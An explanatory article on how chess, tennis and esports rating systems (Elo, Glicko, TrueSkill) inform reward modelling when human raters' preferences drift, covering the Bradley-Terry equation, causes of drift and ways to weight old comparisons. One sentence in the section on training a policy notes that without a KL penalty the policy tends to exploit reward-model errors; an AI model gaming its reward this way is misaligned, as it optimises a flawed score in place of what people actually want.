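# Reward models under drifting preferences: what chess, esports and tennis rating systems can teach

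## The equation that ratings and reward models share

A rating system uses the results of games to give each player a number, and a higher number means a better chance of winning. Chess federations, tennis statisticians and the makers of online games all have to track players who improve, age and take breaks, using noisy results that arrive one at a time. A reward model does a similar job in artificial intelligence. It scores the responses that an AI model writes to prompts, and developers fit it to the choices of raters, people who read two responses and pick the better one. Developers then use the scores to train the AI model that writes the responses, which in this role is called the policy.

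Raters' preferences can drift, or change over time, just as a player's strength can. Rating systems have long had ways to handle drift, but developers usually fit reward models as if preferences were fixed. Methods from one field may work in the other because both start from nearly the same equation.

### Two players and two responses

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the equation in 1952. In the Bradley-Terry model each player has one hidden score, θ, and the chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their scores:

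P(A beats B) = σ(θ_A − θ_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A difference of zero gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 2 gives 88%. For two responses a and a′ to the same prompt x, rewards take the place of the players' scores:

P(a rater prefers a to a′) = σ(r(x,a) − r(x,a′))

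*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives this form from a simple model of choice. The person choosing perceives each option's reward plus a random disturbance, and picks the option with the higher total. If the disturbances follow the Gumbel distribution, which is bell-like, the result is exactly the logistic curve.

In chess, we naturally think of the disturbance as a player's form on the day. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) instead attributes it to the raters, who each judge consistently but with a personal bias, so that the randomness comes from which rater gets the question. On that reading, a change in the pool of raters can change the probability that one response is preferred to another, even if both responses stay the same.

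Since the equation uses only differences between ratings, adding 100 points to every player's rating changes no prediction. Reward models allow even more freedom. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that adding the same amount to every reward for a prompt changes no preference probability, even if the amount differs from prompt to prompt. A high reward therefore means only that a response should be preferred to others for the same prompt, not that it is good.

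### One game in Elo

The physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised the best-known rating system, which the United States Chess Federation introduced in 1960. In its modern form it has two steps. Before a game, the two ratings give A's expected score:

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

After the game, A's rating moves in proportion to the surprise:

new R_A = R_A + K × (S_A − E_A)

Here S_A is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, and B's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. The K-factor, K, sets how far one result can move a rating. *Score-Driven Rating System for Sports* (Holý and Černý, 2026) gives 16 as a common value for advanced players and 32 for weaker or provisional ones.

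Suppose a player rated 1500 meets one rated 1700, with K = 32. The weaker player's expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^0.5), or 0.24. If the weaker player wins, they score 0.76 more than expected, so their rating rises by 32 × 0.76, about 24 points, to 1524. The favourite drops to 1676. In a rematch, the weaker player would have between a 29% and 30% chance instead of 24%. If the favourite had won the first game, each rating would have moved by only about 8 points.

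The numbers 10 and 400 are conventions that make a gap of 400 points equal to odds of 10 to 1. Reward models use base e instead of 10, so one unit of reward equals 400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10, or about 174 points.

| Rating gap (points) | Reward gap | Odds | Chance for the higher-scored side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.58 | 1.8 to 1 | 64% |
| 174 | 1.00 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 200 | 1.15 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
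| 400 | 2.30 | 10 to 1 | 91% |

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used this conversion in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an early and detailed account from the AI company Anthropic. They multiplied differences in reward by 174 to get differences in Elo, and described the two scales as conceptually interchangeable. The scales are interchangeable only as far as the reward model's probabilities match raters' choices. Bai and colleagues found a very good match for a reward model fitted to judgments of helpfulness alone, but a model fitted to a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data was slightly under-confident.

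### Fitting a reward model, then training a policy

Fitting either kind of score requires a measure of how wrong a set of predictions is. The usual choice is log loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability assigned to what happened. In the game above, the ratings gave the actual winner a 24% chance, so the loss is 1.43. If the favourite had won, it would have been 0.27. Predicting 50% for every game gives a loss of 0.693 each time. Even a perfect forecaster can't average zero loss when outcomes are uncertain, and would average about 0.55 over many games with true chances of 24% and 76%.

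For a reward model, the log loss of one comparison is

−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

and training lowers the average of this quantity over all the comparisons in the dataset. The model itself is usually a language model with a small change. Developers remove the final layer, which predicts the next word, and put in its place a layer that outputs a single number, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe. A textbook with the same main title, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), lists many variants of the loss, none of which has become standard. Meta's Llama 2, for instance, demanded a wider margin between the two rewards when raters had expressed a stronger preference, and the Llama 3 team dropped the idea after the gains shrank.

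In Bai and colleagues' study, raters chatted with an AI model, saw two possible replies at each turn, and picked the more helpful one. In a separate task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply. The first batch of data held 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness. The interface also recorded how strong each preference was, but the team used this only to discard the weakest ones, and counted all the remaining comparisons equally.

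Reward models differ from chess ratings in how much data they have for each item they score. A chess player's rating is based on many games. Even public leaderboards that rank whole AI models by human votes have plenty of data for each entry, and Sun and colleagues cite one with 130 models and more than 1.7 million comparisons. But a single response to a prompt typically appears in only one comparison. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that chess has far more games than players, while a preference dataset has about as many responses as comparisons. That is too little data to estimate a separate score for each response. A reward model instead computes scores from features of the text, using weights that all responses share. One rater's choice between two medical answers therefore shifts the scores of many other answers, including ones that no rater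 has seen.

Once the reward model is ready, the policy writes responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Developers also subtract a penalty from the score for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model as it stood before this stage. The penalty is a constant β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Without the penalty, the policy tends to exploit errors in the reward model.

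An outdated reward model matters because this objective can amplify old preferences. In the ideal solution, which Zeng and colleagues write out, the policy's probability for a response is the reference probability multiplied by e^(reward/β) and then rescaled so that the total is 1. If two responses have a reward gap of 1.15, which corresponds to 76% of raters preferring one of them, and β is 0.1, the ideal policy multiplies the reference odds in favour of the preferred response by about 100,000. Actual training only approximates this solution, but it can still turn a moderate majority among raters into near-certainty in the policy, even if raters' preferences have changed since the reward model was trained.

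Direct preference optimisation (DPO) avoids training a separate reward model by rearranging the formula for the optimal policy to express reward in terms of the policy. The difference in reward between two responses then equals β times the difference between their log-probability ratios, where each ratio compares a response's probability under the policy with its probability under the reference model. Developers put that expression into the same log loss and train the policy directly on the raters' choices.

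### An Elo update is one gradient step

Elo presented his rule as common sense: raise the rating of a player who does better than expected. It is also a standard step in machine learning. Write p for A's predicted chance of winning, on the natural scale, and S for the result. The log loss of that one game is

−[S ln p + (1 − S) ln(1 − p)]

The slope of this loss with respect to A's score is −(S − p), and with respect to B's score it is +(S − p). Gradient descent lowers a loss by moving each parameter a small step against its slope. With a step size, or learning rate, of μ, that gives

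new θ_A = θ_A + μ(S − p)

and the opposite change for B. Multiply through by 174 to return to chess points, and the result is Elo's update with K = 174μ. The K-factor is a learning rate in different units. K = 32 corresponds to a rate of about 0.18, and K = 16 to about 0.09.

The slope is so simple because the logistic curve's own slope, p(1 − p), cancels the same factor in the denominator, which comes from differentiating the logarithms. Holý and Černý prove that no other curve gives an exact match, and Szczecinski (2026) reaches the same result in *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians*. Elo's original curve was Gaussian, so his first system only approximated this gradient step.

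Reward-model training uses the same error term as Elo, the difference between the rater's choice and the model's prediction. Elo uses this error to update the two players' ratings, while reward-model training uses it to update weights shared across all responses.

Reading K as a learning rate also explains the effect of its size. A large K tracks changes in strength quickly but also reacts more to luck. Szczecinski simulated 30 players of fixed strength and compared the results with simple formulas. At K = 20, a new rating loses about two-thirds of its initial error in 35 games, then fluctuates around the player's true strength with a standard deviation of about 42 points. At K = 60, the same reduction takes only about 12 games, but the standard deviation rises to about 72 points. This noise also makes predictions worse. In the K = 60 simulation, dividing rating gaps by about 1.4 before forecasting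 reduced log loss from 0.62 to 0.60.

### Moving strength, pooled preferences

The Bradley-Terry equation has no term for time, so whether old and new results count equally depends on how one fits it. The chess-AI paper *CHSM8* (2026) fits one strength to each of 20 computer players, using all 64,746 games at once. Pooling the games makes sense there because a finished program's strength doesn't change from game to game.

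Players' strength changes over time, and rating systems allow for that. In *A State-Space Perspective on Modelling and Inference for Online Skill Rating*, Duffield, Power and Rimella (2023) use a state-space model, which treats a player's strength as a hidden quantity that changes between matches and is observed only through results. Elo does not model this change explicitly, but it can adapt because K stays above zero however many games a player has played, so each new result reduces the weight of older ones. Holý and Černý show that ratings updated this way tend to follow a player's true strength as it changes.

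*Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) tested eight datasets, among them chess, tennis, StarCraft and human votes on AI models. All eight departed from a fixed Bradley-Terry model by more than chance could explain, and there were separate signs that players' skills and the way opponents were matched changed over time. Elo still predicted well, often better than systems with many more parameters. The paper explains this with a theorem about gradient descent that holds even when conditions change. But the theorem compares Elo only with the best single set of fixed ratings chosen in hindsight, and it assumes a learning rate that shrinks over time, so it does not guarantee that a constant K will closely track a player whose skill is changing.

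Standard reward modelling pools all comparisons. Its loss is a plain average with no term for the date of a comparison, and, as Liu and colleagues point out, it also assumes that all raters share one underlying set of preferences. DPO uses the same average and so makes the same assumptions. If preferences don't change, pooling is the efficient choice because every comparison adds information.

Bai and colleagues' project shows how the assumption can conflict with the way data accumulate. For about five weeks, the team gave raters newly trained policies to compare roughly once a week. The group of raters changed during the project, and the team thought that rater quality had probably improved. The team still trained the final models on all the data, old and new, with equal weight. The 22,000 comparisons from those last weeks made up less than a fifth of the helpfulness data.

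Several options lie between pooling all results and keeping only the latest. The simplest is to discount comparisons as they age. Three successors to Elo go further and track how uncertain each rating is. Glicko, by the statistician Mark Glickman, gives every rating a rating deviation (RD), a standard deviation that shrinks with results and grows with time. Glicko-2 adds a volatility, an estimate of how fast each player's strength tends to drift. TrueSkill, which Microsoft built for online games, also gives each player a mean and a standard deviation, but it uses a Gaussian curve and can rate members of teams.

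The added complexity of Glicko and TrueSkill improves accuracy over Elo less than one might expect. On 11.6 million online chess games, Tang and colleagues measured a log loss of 0.639 for Elo, 0.635 for Glicko and 0.631 for TrueSkill. In professional tennis, all three fell between 0.621 and 0.624. In StarCraft, TrueSkill did worse than Elo, at 0.583 against 0.571.

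## Establish what is changing

When a chess player's results improve, the player has changed but the rules of chess have not. In reward modelling, by contrast, a response is a fixed piece of text, and raters seldom compare the same two responses twice. If people today would reject an answer they would have chosen a year ago, the judges or the conditions in which they judge have changed.

### The drift is in the shared weights

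Rating systems attach drift to the items, so every player has a strength that can wander. In a reward model, what drifts is the set of weights that all responses share. In the simplest form, which Liu, Shi and Sun set out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the score is

r(x,y) = η · φ(x,y)

Here φ(x,y) is a list of numbers describing the prompt and the response, η is a list of weights, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. A language model produces φ(x,y), which has 4,096 entries for the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA. Fitting the weights is then a logistic regression on the difference between two such φ lists.

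The entries rarely have a plain meaning, but suppose one of them records length and has a weight of 0.4 per hundred words. All else equal, a response 200 words longer than its rival scores 0.8 higher and wins 69% of the time, and one 300 words longer wins 77% of the time. If raters come to care less about length and the weight falls to 0.1, those win rates drop to 55% and 57%. Win rates between responses of equal length don't change. The change in this one weight shifts every response's score in proportion to its length.

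This makes drift easier to detect than it would be in chess, because any comparison between responses of different lengths gives some evidence about the weight. It also makes a false alarm more harmful. A team that mistakes some other change in its data for a change in taste will rescore every response, whereas a federation that misreads one player's bad month gets only one rating wrong.

### Six changes that look alike

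The first sign of drift is usually a change in some rate, such as how often raters pick the shorter of two answers. At least six things can cause such a change.

| What changed | What would reveal it | Would a time-varying reward help? |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' taste | The same raters, under the same instructions, change their answers to the same pairs, mostly in one direction | Yes |
| The pool of raters | Continuing raters hold steady, but newcomers differ from those who left | Only if the new pool is the one the policy should serve; otherwise reweight the groups |
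| The labelling instructions | Many raters change at once, on the date of the new version | Not a gradual one; relabel old pairs or treat each version separately |
| Fatigue | Answers shift with time on task and recover after a break | No; shorten sessions or correct for time on task |
| The prompts | Rates hold steady within each kind of prompt | No; reweight the prompts and collect more of the new kinds |
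| The policy's responses | Answers to stored pairs hold steady, but rates on fresh pairs move | No; collect comparisons of the new responses |

Rating systems assume slow drift and discount old results, a remedy that is clearly called for only when tastes change. It can do harm when the cause is different. New instructions take effect overnight, so a model that assumes slow drift will take weeks to adjust and will mix the old and new standards in the meantime. Fatigue returns every afternoon, so a model that tracks it will keep adjusting to the time of day. Discounting old comparisons because the policy has improved throws away judgments that are still valid.

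### A change of mix

A change in the pool of raters can look exactly like a change of taste. Suppose that a team uses two groups of raters. In the first group, 80% of choices favour the shorter answer, and in the second group 40% do. At the start, the first group supplies 70% of the labels, so the pooled rate is

0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 40% = 68%

A contract ends, another begins, and the first group's share falls to 30%. The pooled rate becomes

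0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 40% = 52%

Nobody has changed their mind, but a reward model fitted to each period would estimate the shorter answer's advantage at 0.75 in the first and 0.08 in the second, or 131 and 14 points on the chess scale. A model with a drifting weight would show the preference for shorter answers almost disappearing, although the true advantage stayed at 1.39 in one group and −0.41 in the other.

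The remedy is to hold the mix of groups constant. If each group counts for half, the rate is 60% in both periods. Choosing the weights means deciding whom the policy should serve, and data on drift can't settle that. The better target may be 52% if the pool changed because the product's users changed, but probably not if it changed because a vendor was cheaper.

The same arithmetic applies to two kinds of prompt as to two groups of raters, but the consequences are milder. A reward model receives the prompt as input, so it can learn that people want short answers to one kind of question and long answers to another, and its scores needn't change when the proportions of the two kinds change. It usually doesn't receive the rater's identity, so a change in the rater pool changes its scores.

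### New responses and new instructions

Several of these causes often act together. *Llama 2* (2023) describes more than a million comparisons that Meta collected in 14 weekly batches. Over time, annotators rated a growing share of pairs as nearly equal and expressed strong preferences less often. Meta attributes this to its newer policies writing better responses, since two good answers are harder to tell apart. A fixed reward function would produce the same pattern, because the predicted probability of choosing either response approaches 50% as the gap between their scores shrinks. But during those weeks Meta was also adding annotators and deliberately collecting longer conversations, and the existing annotators were getting used to the task. Weekly totals aren't enough to determine how much each cause contributed.

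New responses can also change the judges. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) introduced the term criteria drift for something its participants did while grading a model's outputs: they kept revising their criteria as they read, much as teachers adjust a marking scheme once they have seen the common mistakes. The paper concludes that people may need to grade again whenever the outputs change. A policy update and a change of taste can therefore arrive on the same day. To separate them, a team has to show raters old pairs after they have worked with the new responses. (The policy may also shape what raters come to like, which is a separate problem of feedback.)

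Changes to instructions are the easiest cause to put a date on, provided that someone kept the old versions. *Who Drifted* (2026) made such a change on purpose, with AI models as judges. The judges scored responses from 0 to 4, and under the stricter instructions they had to choose the lower score when unsure between two. The new instructions also penalised every omission and unsupported claim, which lowers some scores more than others and so can change pairwise choices. Taking the same amount off every score would not change those choices, since they depend only on the differences between scores.

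### Fatigue, practice and strain

Raters change during a day's work too. *Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data* (2024), a laboratory study, reported signs of fatigue after about an hour. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three people labelled the sentiment of tweets in batches. The typical time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in the training batch to under 9 seconds by the sixth, and all three drifted towards longer runs of the same label. Long runs suggest that people are labelling without much thought. Speed alone was a poor warning sign, though, because the annotators spent about as long on tweets they disagreed on as on tweets where they all agreed.

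Some of the change comes from raters learning. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people labelled the same items for techniques of social influence before and after the main task. Their agreement with their own earlier labels averaged 0.44 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Experts averaged 0.51 and non-experts 0.39. According to the paper, perfect agreement would have ruled out any gain in competence. A team that trains its raters should expect some of their answers to change, and may prefer the later ones.

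*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) considers a slower process, in which distressing material, heavy workloads and poor support alter what raters reward. If a fraction f of the labels comes from raters in such a state, and the state raises the chance of choosing a response by δ, the pooled probability of choosing it moves from p₀ to p₀ + fδ. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, a response that would have been chosen 50% of the time is chosen 53% of the time. This corresponds to a reward gap of 0.12, which, with a KL penalty of β = 0.1, multiplies the optimal policy's odds of producing that response over the alternative by about 3.3.

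Collecting more labels doesn't remove a shift of this kind, because the shift moves the average. Shared working conditions also make raters' answers correlated, so the answers provide less information than the same number of independent ones. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, and answers within a group have a correlation of 0.1, their answers provide about as much information as those of 48 independent raters.

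All of these numbers are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a hypothesis and a plan for an audit, but no direct evidence that strain has altered any reward model. Most knowledge about strain in this kind of work comes from content moderation. Their most direct test would check whether raters come to favour unconditionally comforting answers the longer they are exposed to distressing material, but it needs records that only the companies hold. If raters' choices stayed stable over time after controlling for topic, model version and instructions, that would weaken the hypothesis.

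### Asking the same people again

A person's answer can change even when their preference hasn't, which limits the obvious test of asking them the same question twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people returned after three days and judged 75 stored pairs of AI responses again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 pairs (68%). The figure was 74% for pairs where they had first called one response much better, and 59% where they had called it slightly better.

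A judge with perfectly stable preferences could produce the same figures. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each choice is a fresh draw from a fixed probability. Someone who picks one response 80% of the time, which corresponds to a constant reward gap of 1.39, will match their own earlier choice with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%. The sample was also small, and some of the 24 mismatches may have been moves to "about the same" rather than reversals.

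Larger studies suggest that people change their answers more often when the choice is close. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the cases in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two experiments, with 52 people in the analysis, participants departed from their usual answer at most 1% of the time on cases where nearly everyone agreed, and 12% to 14% of the time on contested cases. The unusual answers took longer than the usual ones, so haste is not a good explanation. People were also more consistent when their other choices implied a strong preference for one patient over the other, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts.

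In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) ran a similar study with 404 people who completed at least three sessions, typically about two days apart. Average instability ranged from 6% to 20% across cases. They also fitted a separate model to each person's 60 choices in each session. The models agreed less when the sessions were further apart, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

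The averages hid large differences between people. For 147 participants, both the repeated answers and the fitted models were relatively stable, and for 153 neither was. A Bradley-Terry model trained on one person's choices made errors 16 percentage points more often in the unstable group. In that group, the models also made more errors when predicting choices further ahead, clearly so for three of the four sessions used for training. This is some evidence that preferences really changed within two weeks, but it doesn't show why. Many of the steadier participants came to rely on fewer features of the patients, which could mean that they had worked out what mattered to them or that they were tired. Keswani and colleagues think reweighting towards recent choices may suit people who have worked out what matters to them, while random inconsistency calls for training methods that tolerate noise.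 They doubt that a team can tell which case it faces from choices alone.

Models fitted to a person's judgments in different sessions can disagree even when the person's preferences haven't changed. Boerstler and colleagues simulated judges who always applied one fixed rule, fitted a logistic regression to each session, and found that the fitted models agreed on only 89% of possible cases. Models fitted to real participants agreed on 83%. About 11 of the 17 percentage points of disagreement would therefore have appeared even if the participants had never changed how they judged.

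### Labels without a preference behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that some labels don't reflect a preference, because people often answer questions on which they have no opinion or put together a view from whatever is on their mind. They examined PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot responses, and found that in 136 of 683 pairs of near-identical items, the same person's two scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

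In 44 of the inconsistencies, the text was exactly the same both times. The team judged that 25 of these had no preference behind them, 14 were preferences constructed on the spot, 4 were mistakes in doing the task, and 1 was a genuine but unsettled view. The team selected these cases because the scores differed, so the breakdown can't show how common each type is among labels in general. Scores out of 100 can also show inconsistencies that a choice between two responses would not, because someone may score everything higher on a good day and still rank the responses in the same order.

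A second dataset, PluriHarms, shows that simply dropping inconsistent raters would be risky. Raters with above-average inconsistency judged content 13 points less harmful on average, and filtering out highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. A team that introduced such a filter halfway through a project would change its pool of raters and cause the same kind of shift as in the change-of-mix example.

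Stability also depends on how closely the task follows rules. In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), a single annotator marked the grammar of medieval Latin documents and, when the same phrases recurred weeks or months later, made the same decision at least 99% of the time. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had an expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label the role of each one. Months later, the expert divided the texts in much the same places but labeled the segments differently. Judging which of two answers is kinder or wiser is probably more like labeling the myth segments than marking Latin grammar.

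Sometimes people change their answer because they have learned something. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked eight people to rate their conversations with chatbots, and then to rate them again when a related email arrived, on average 44 hours later. Across 71 conversations, trust fell 32 times and rose 8 times (p = 0.045). This is weak evidence, with so few people and five qualities tested. In the interviews, one participant described confidently telling colleagues about a workplace policy on a chatbot's word, then finding out that the policy no longer applied. That person's taste hadn't changed, and for cases like this a team would do better to collect delayed judgments than to let the reward drift.

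### Drift over months and years

Almost all of this evidence covers days or weeks, or tasks other than choosing between AI responses. Researchers have hardly measured how these choices drift naturally over longer periods. The experiments on NS-DPO, a version of DPO that gives recent comparisons more weight, used simulated drift.

The main exception comes from a public website where people put their own questions to two AI models and vote on the answers. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), which describes the site, reports about 240,000 votes from more than 90,000 users in the site's first nine months or so. That is fewer than three votes per user, so the voters are always changing. The mix of models changes too, partly by design, because the site steers votes towards pairs close in strength.

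*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) got round this by following pairs of models that had not changed. For more than a year, voters increasingly voted that both answers from these pairs were bad. Among voter identifiers seen for at least a month, the rate of such votes rose by about 1.9 percentage points a month. The rise was still 1.5 points after allowing for the number of earlier votes, so experience on the site explains only part of it. Newcomers were also harsher than earlier newcomers, so both the pool and the individual voters were becoming harsher. Measured changes in the prompts, the interface and the way the site ran the models did not account for the trend.

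Yet in 2024, when voters did choose between two answers, they picked the stronger model about as often at the end of the year as at the start. For a reward model, this is the more important result. A voter whose standards rise rates both answers lower, and if both ratings fall equally, the comparison between them doesn't change. The line between acceptable and unacceptable drifted, but pairwise training doesn't use that line. The measure is coarse, though, because voters could favour the stronger model just as often while changing their minds about length, tone or caution.

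### A diagnostic procedure

Preference data normally lack repeated comparisons, so a team has to add them to find out whether its own raters are drifting. It should save a few hundred comparisons, both close and easy, and keep the prompt, responses and instructions fixed. It can then mix them into raters' ordinary work on a schedule, perhaps monthly, with earlier choices hidden and the left-right order shuffled. Some repeats should come on the same day and others after months. The same-day repeats measure noise, and only disagreement beyond that level points to drift. If raters remember their earlier answers, the same-day repeats will understate the noise and so exaggerate the drift. Shuffling the order and leaving plenty of other work between repeats helps prevent this.

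The direction of the changes is more informative than their number. If a rater's probability of choosing the shorter answer stays at p, the chance of switching from short to long is p(1 − p), and so is the chance of switching back. Noise therefore produces about as many switches one way as the other. If 100 of 500 repeated choices change, noise alone would produce roughly 50 switches each way, with a standard deviation of 5. A split of 65 to 35 would be hard to attribute to chance, and would mean that the rate had moved by 30 in 500, or 6 percentage points. The uncertainty is larger if a few raters supplied most of the repeats. Each quality the team cares about needs a separate count, since a move towards brevity won't show up in a count of moves towards caution.

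*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a stylistic habit in research papers, includes such a check. Two annotators marked examples as annoying or not, with 80 hidden repeats each. The first kept 61 labels and the second kept 67. The first annotator switched into "annoying" three times and out of it four times, which is about what noise would produce. The second made only two such switches, too few to show much, but a plot of that annotator's labels in the order they were made showed a shift that the repeats had missed. The rate of "annoying" labels on one group of recent papers jumped from 5.6% to 10.0% between two batches labelled on different days, and was flat within each batch.

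The team should first compare how raters who worked in both periods answered the same stored pairs each time. If their answers moved in one direction, the raters themselves have changed, and the dates of new instructions or training may explain why. If their answers held steady but the pool's rate moved, the team should next compare newcomers with leavers on the stored pairs. If everyone's answers to the stored pairs held steady, the cause lies in the new prompts or responses. Placing the stored pairs at random points in a session lets the team check for fatigue with the same data. Some raters should see the set for the first time each month, because repeated questioning can change people. One participant in Gebreegziabher and colleagues' study grew more critical of chatbots through answering the surveys.

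The last step is to refit the model for each period, which can detect changes in qualities that the stored set doesn't cover. The team should use the same number of comparisons for every period, keep the description φ fixed, and refit only the weights η. It should then compare the fitted models' predictions on the stored pairs, since different weights can predict the same choices. To estimate how much the predictions would differ without drift, the team can fit one model to all periods, sample simulated choices from its probabilities for the pairs that raters saw, and refit by period to those choices in the same way. Sampling the choices includes in the baseline the rater noise that a deterministic judge would leave out.

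All of this depends on recording a rater identifier, a timestamp, and the versions of the instructions and the policy for each comparison. Without the identifier, analysts cannot reliably tell later whether raters' tastes changed or the mix of raters did.

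## Set how fast old comparisons lose weight

If repeated comparisons show that raters' tastes are changing, a team has to decide how quickly old comparisons should lose weight. Scores lag behind current preferences if the weight falls too slowly, and they become noisy if it falls too quickly, because they then depend on only a few recent comparisons. Elo's K-factor controls the same tradeoff, and in a simple case both kinds of error are easy to calculate.

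### Lag and noise in Elo

Suppose a player's rating is x points too low. They play opponents of equal strength whose ratings are correct, and there are no draws. Between level players, Elo's expected score rises by ln(10)/1600, or 0.00144, for each extra rating point. The player therefore scores 0.00144x more per game, on average, than the rating predicts, and Elo multiplies that surplus by K. Each game removes a fraction

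a = 0.00144 × K

of the error. With K = 32 the fraction is 4.6%, which halves the error in about 15 games. With K = 16 it is 2.3%, and halving takes about 30 games.

Luck keeps adding new error. The result of an even game is always 0.5 away from the expected score, so it moves the rating up or down by K/2 points. The variance V of the rating around its true value settles where these moves balance the corrections:

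V = (1 − a)²V + K²/4

Solving for the standard deviation gives about 9.3√K points, which is 53 points for K = 32 and 37 for K = 16. The formula also gives 42 for K = 20 and 72 for K = 60, which agrees with Szczecinski's simulations. Halving K reduces the standard deviation by only 29%, while errors take twice as long to fade.

When a player's strength changes, their rating lags behind. Someone who improves by one point per game will have a rating about 22 points too low at K = 32, and 43 points too low at K = 16. If strength instead changes at random, with a standard deviation of s points per game, we can add s² to the right-hand side of the equation and find that the total error is smallest near K = 2s. So K = 32 suits a player whose strength typically shifts by 16 points between games, or 160 points over 100 games.

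Rating errors shrink more slowly when games are lopsided. Against opponents 400 points away, the expected-score curve is only a third as steep as against equal opponents, and the half-life at K = 32 rises from 15 games to 45, while the noise stays about the same. Likewise, a preference comparison with an obvious winner does little to correct an outdated reward.

### How chess and tennis vary K

Chess federations use a larger K for players whose ratings are still settling. *Empirical parameterization of the Elo Rating System* (Maitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) reports that the International Chess Federation (FIDE) and the United States Chess Federation both vary K with a combination of games played, current rating and age. It describes 60, 30 and 16 as the baseline sequence in major online chess systems, with K falling as a player gains experience.

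Maitra and colleagues tried several such schedules on 4.6 million games of online Ludo, and they made little difference. A constant K of 30 had an F1 score (a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.548, compared with 0.554 for the best schedules. But Ludo depends heavily on dice, and the game had only recently launched, so it would have been hard to show an advantage for any schedule.

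Tennis lowers K smoothly. FiveThirtyEight, a data-journalism site, published a schedule in 2015 that Kovalchik (2016), in *Searching for the GOAT of tennis win prediction*, gives as

K = 250 / (m + 5)^0.4

where m is the number of matches in the player's career so far. K starts at 131, falls to 60 after 30 matches, 39 after 100 and 21 after 500. Grand Slam matches count 10% extra. If K fell in proportion to 1/m, a rating would turn into an equal-weight average over the whole career. With a power of 0.4 it falls more slowly, so recent matches keep an advantage.

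A player's experience is only a rough guide to how much to trust their rating. *Elo, Meet COVID-19* explains that Tennis Abstract raises a player's K by a little over 50% after an injury, then returns it to normal over the next 20 matches. Rating systems that track uncertainty directly, such as those Duffield and colleagues describe, make this kind of adjustment automatically. Ultimate Tennis Statistics doubles K to produce a separate rating for recent form, which by the calculation above halves the lag and adds about 41% to the noise.

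Old matches can be worth keeping even in a sport where form changes. Kovalchik tested forecasts of 2,395 men's tennis matches from 2014. The FiveThirtyEight method predicted 67% of winners using about a year of results and 70% using whole careers. In matches involving a top-30 player, accuracy was 75% either way. The gain came from matches between lower-ranked players, where accuracy rose from 59% to 64%, probably because a single year of results includes few of their matches.

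A reward model has no counterpart to m, since all responses share the same weights. Developers usually lower the learning rate during training, but they also shuffle the data, so the learning rate applied to a comparison doesn't depend on its age.

### Four treatments of old data

| Treatment | Weight of a comparison of age s | What the team must keep | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant step, as in Elo | (1 − a)^s, with s counted in updates | Only the current scores | The volume and order of the data set the memory |
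| Sliding window of length w | 1 while s is below w, then 0 | Comparisons inside the window | Older evidence vanishes, even where it still holds |
| Exponential discount | γ^s, with s counted in time steps | All comparisons, with dates | Outdated labels linger at low weight |
| Equal-weight batch refit | 1 | All comparisons | The fit cannot follow drift |

The γ in the table is the discount factor. At γ = 0.95 per step, a comparison loses half its weight in ln(0.5)/ln(0.95) = 13.5 steps, and the weights of all past steps add up to 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 steps' worth of new data. The weighted average is only as noisy as an equally weighted average over (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) = 39 steps, because including many lightly weighted comparisons still cancels some random error.

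A sliding window of 39 steps has the same noise as this discount and the same average data age, 19 steps, so it lags by the same amount when preferences move at a steady pace. The two differ after a sudden change. New data make up half of the total weight after 13.5 steps under the discount, compared with 19.5 steps under the window. But after 39 steps the window contains only new data, while the discount still gives 14% of the weight to data from before the change.

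In tennis, keeping older data at reduced weight gave better predictions than discarding them. Kovalchik fitted a Bradley-Terry model to one year of results and then to two, with the earlier year at half weight. Accuracy rose from 62% to 65%, and log loss fell from 0.67 to 0.65. But too long a window can make predictions worse. In an earlier study that Kovalchik reviews, estimates of players' chances on serve gave the best predictions when they were based on the past 12 months rather than 6 or 18.

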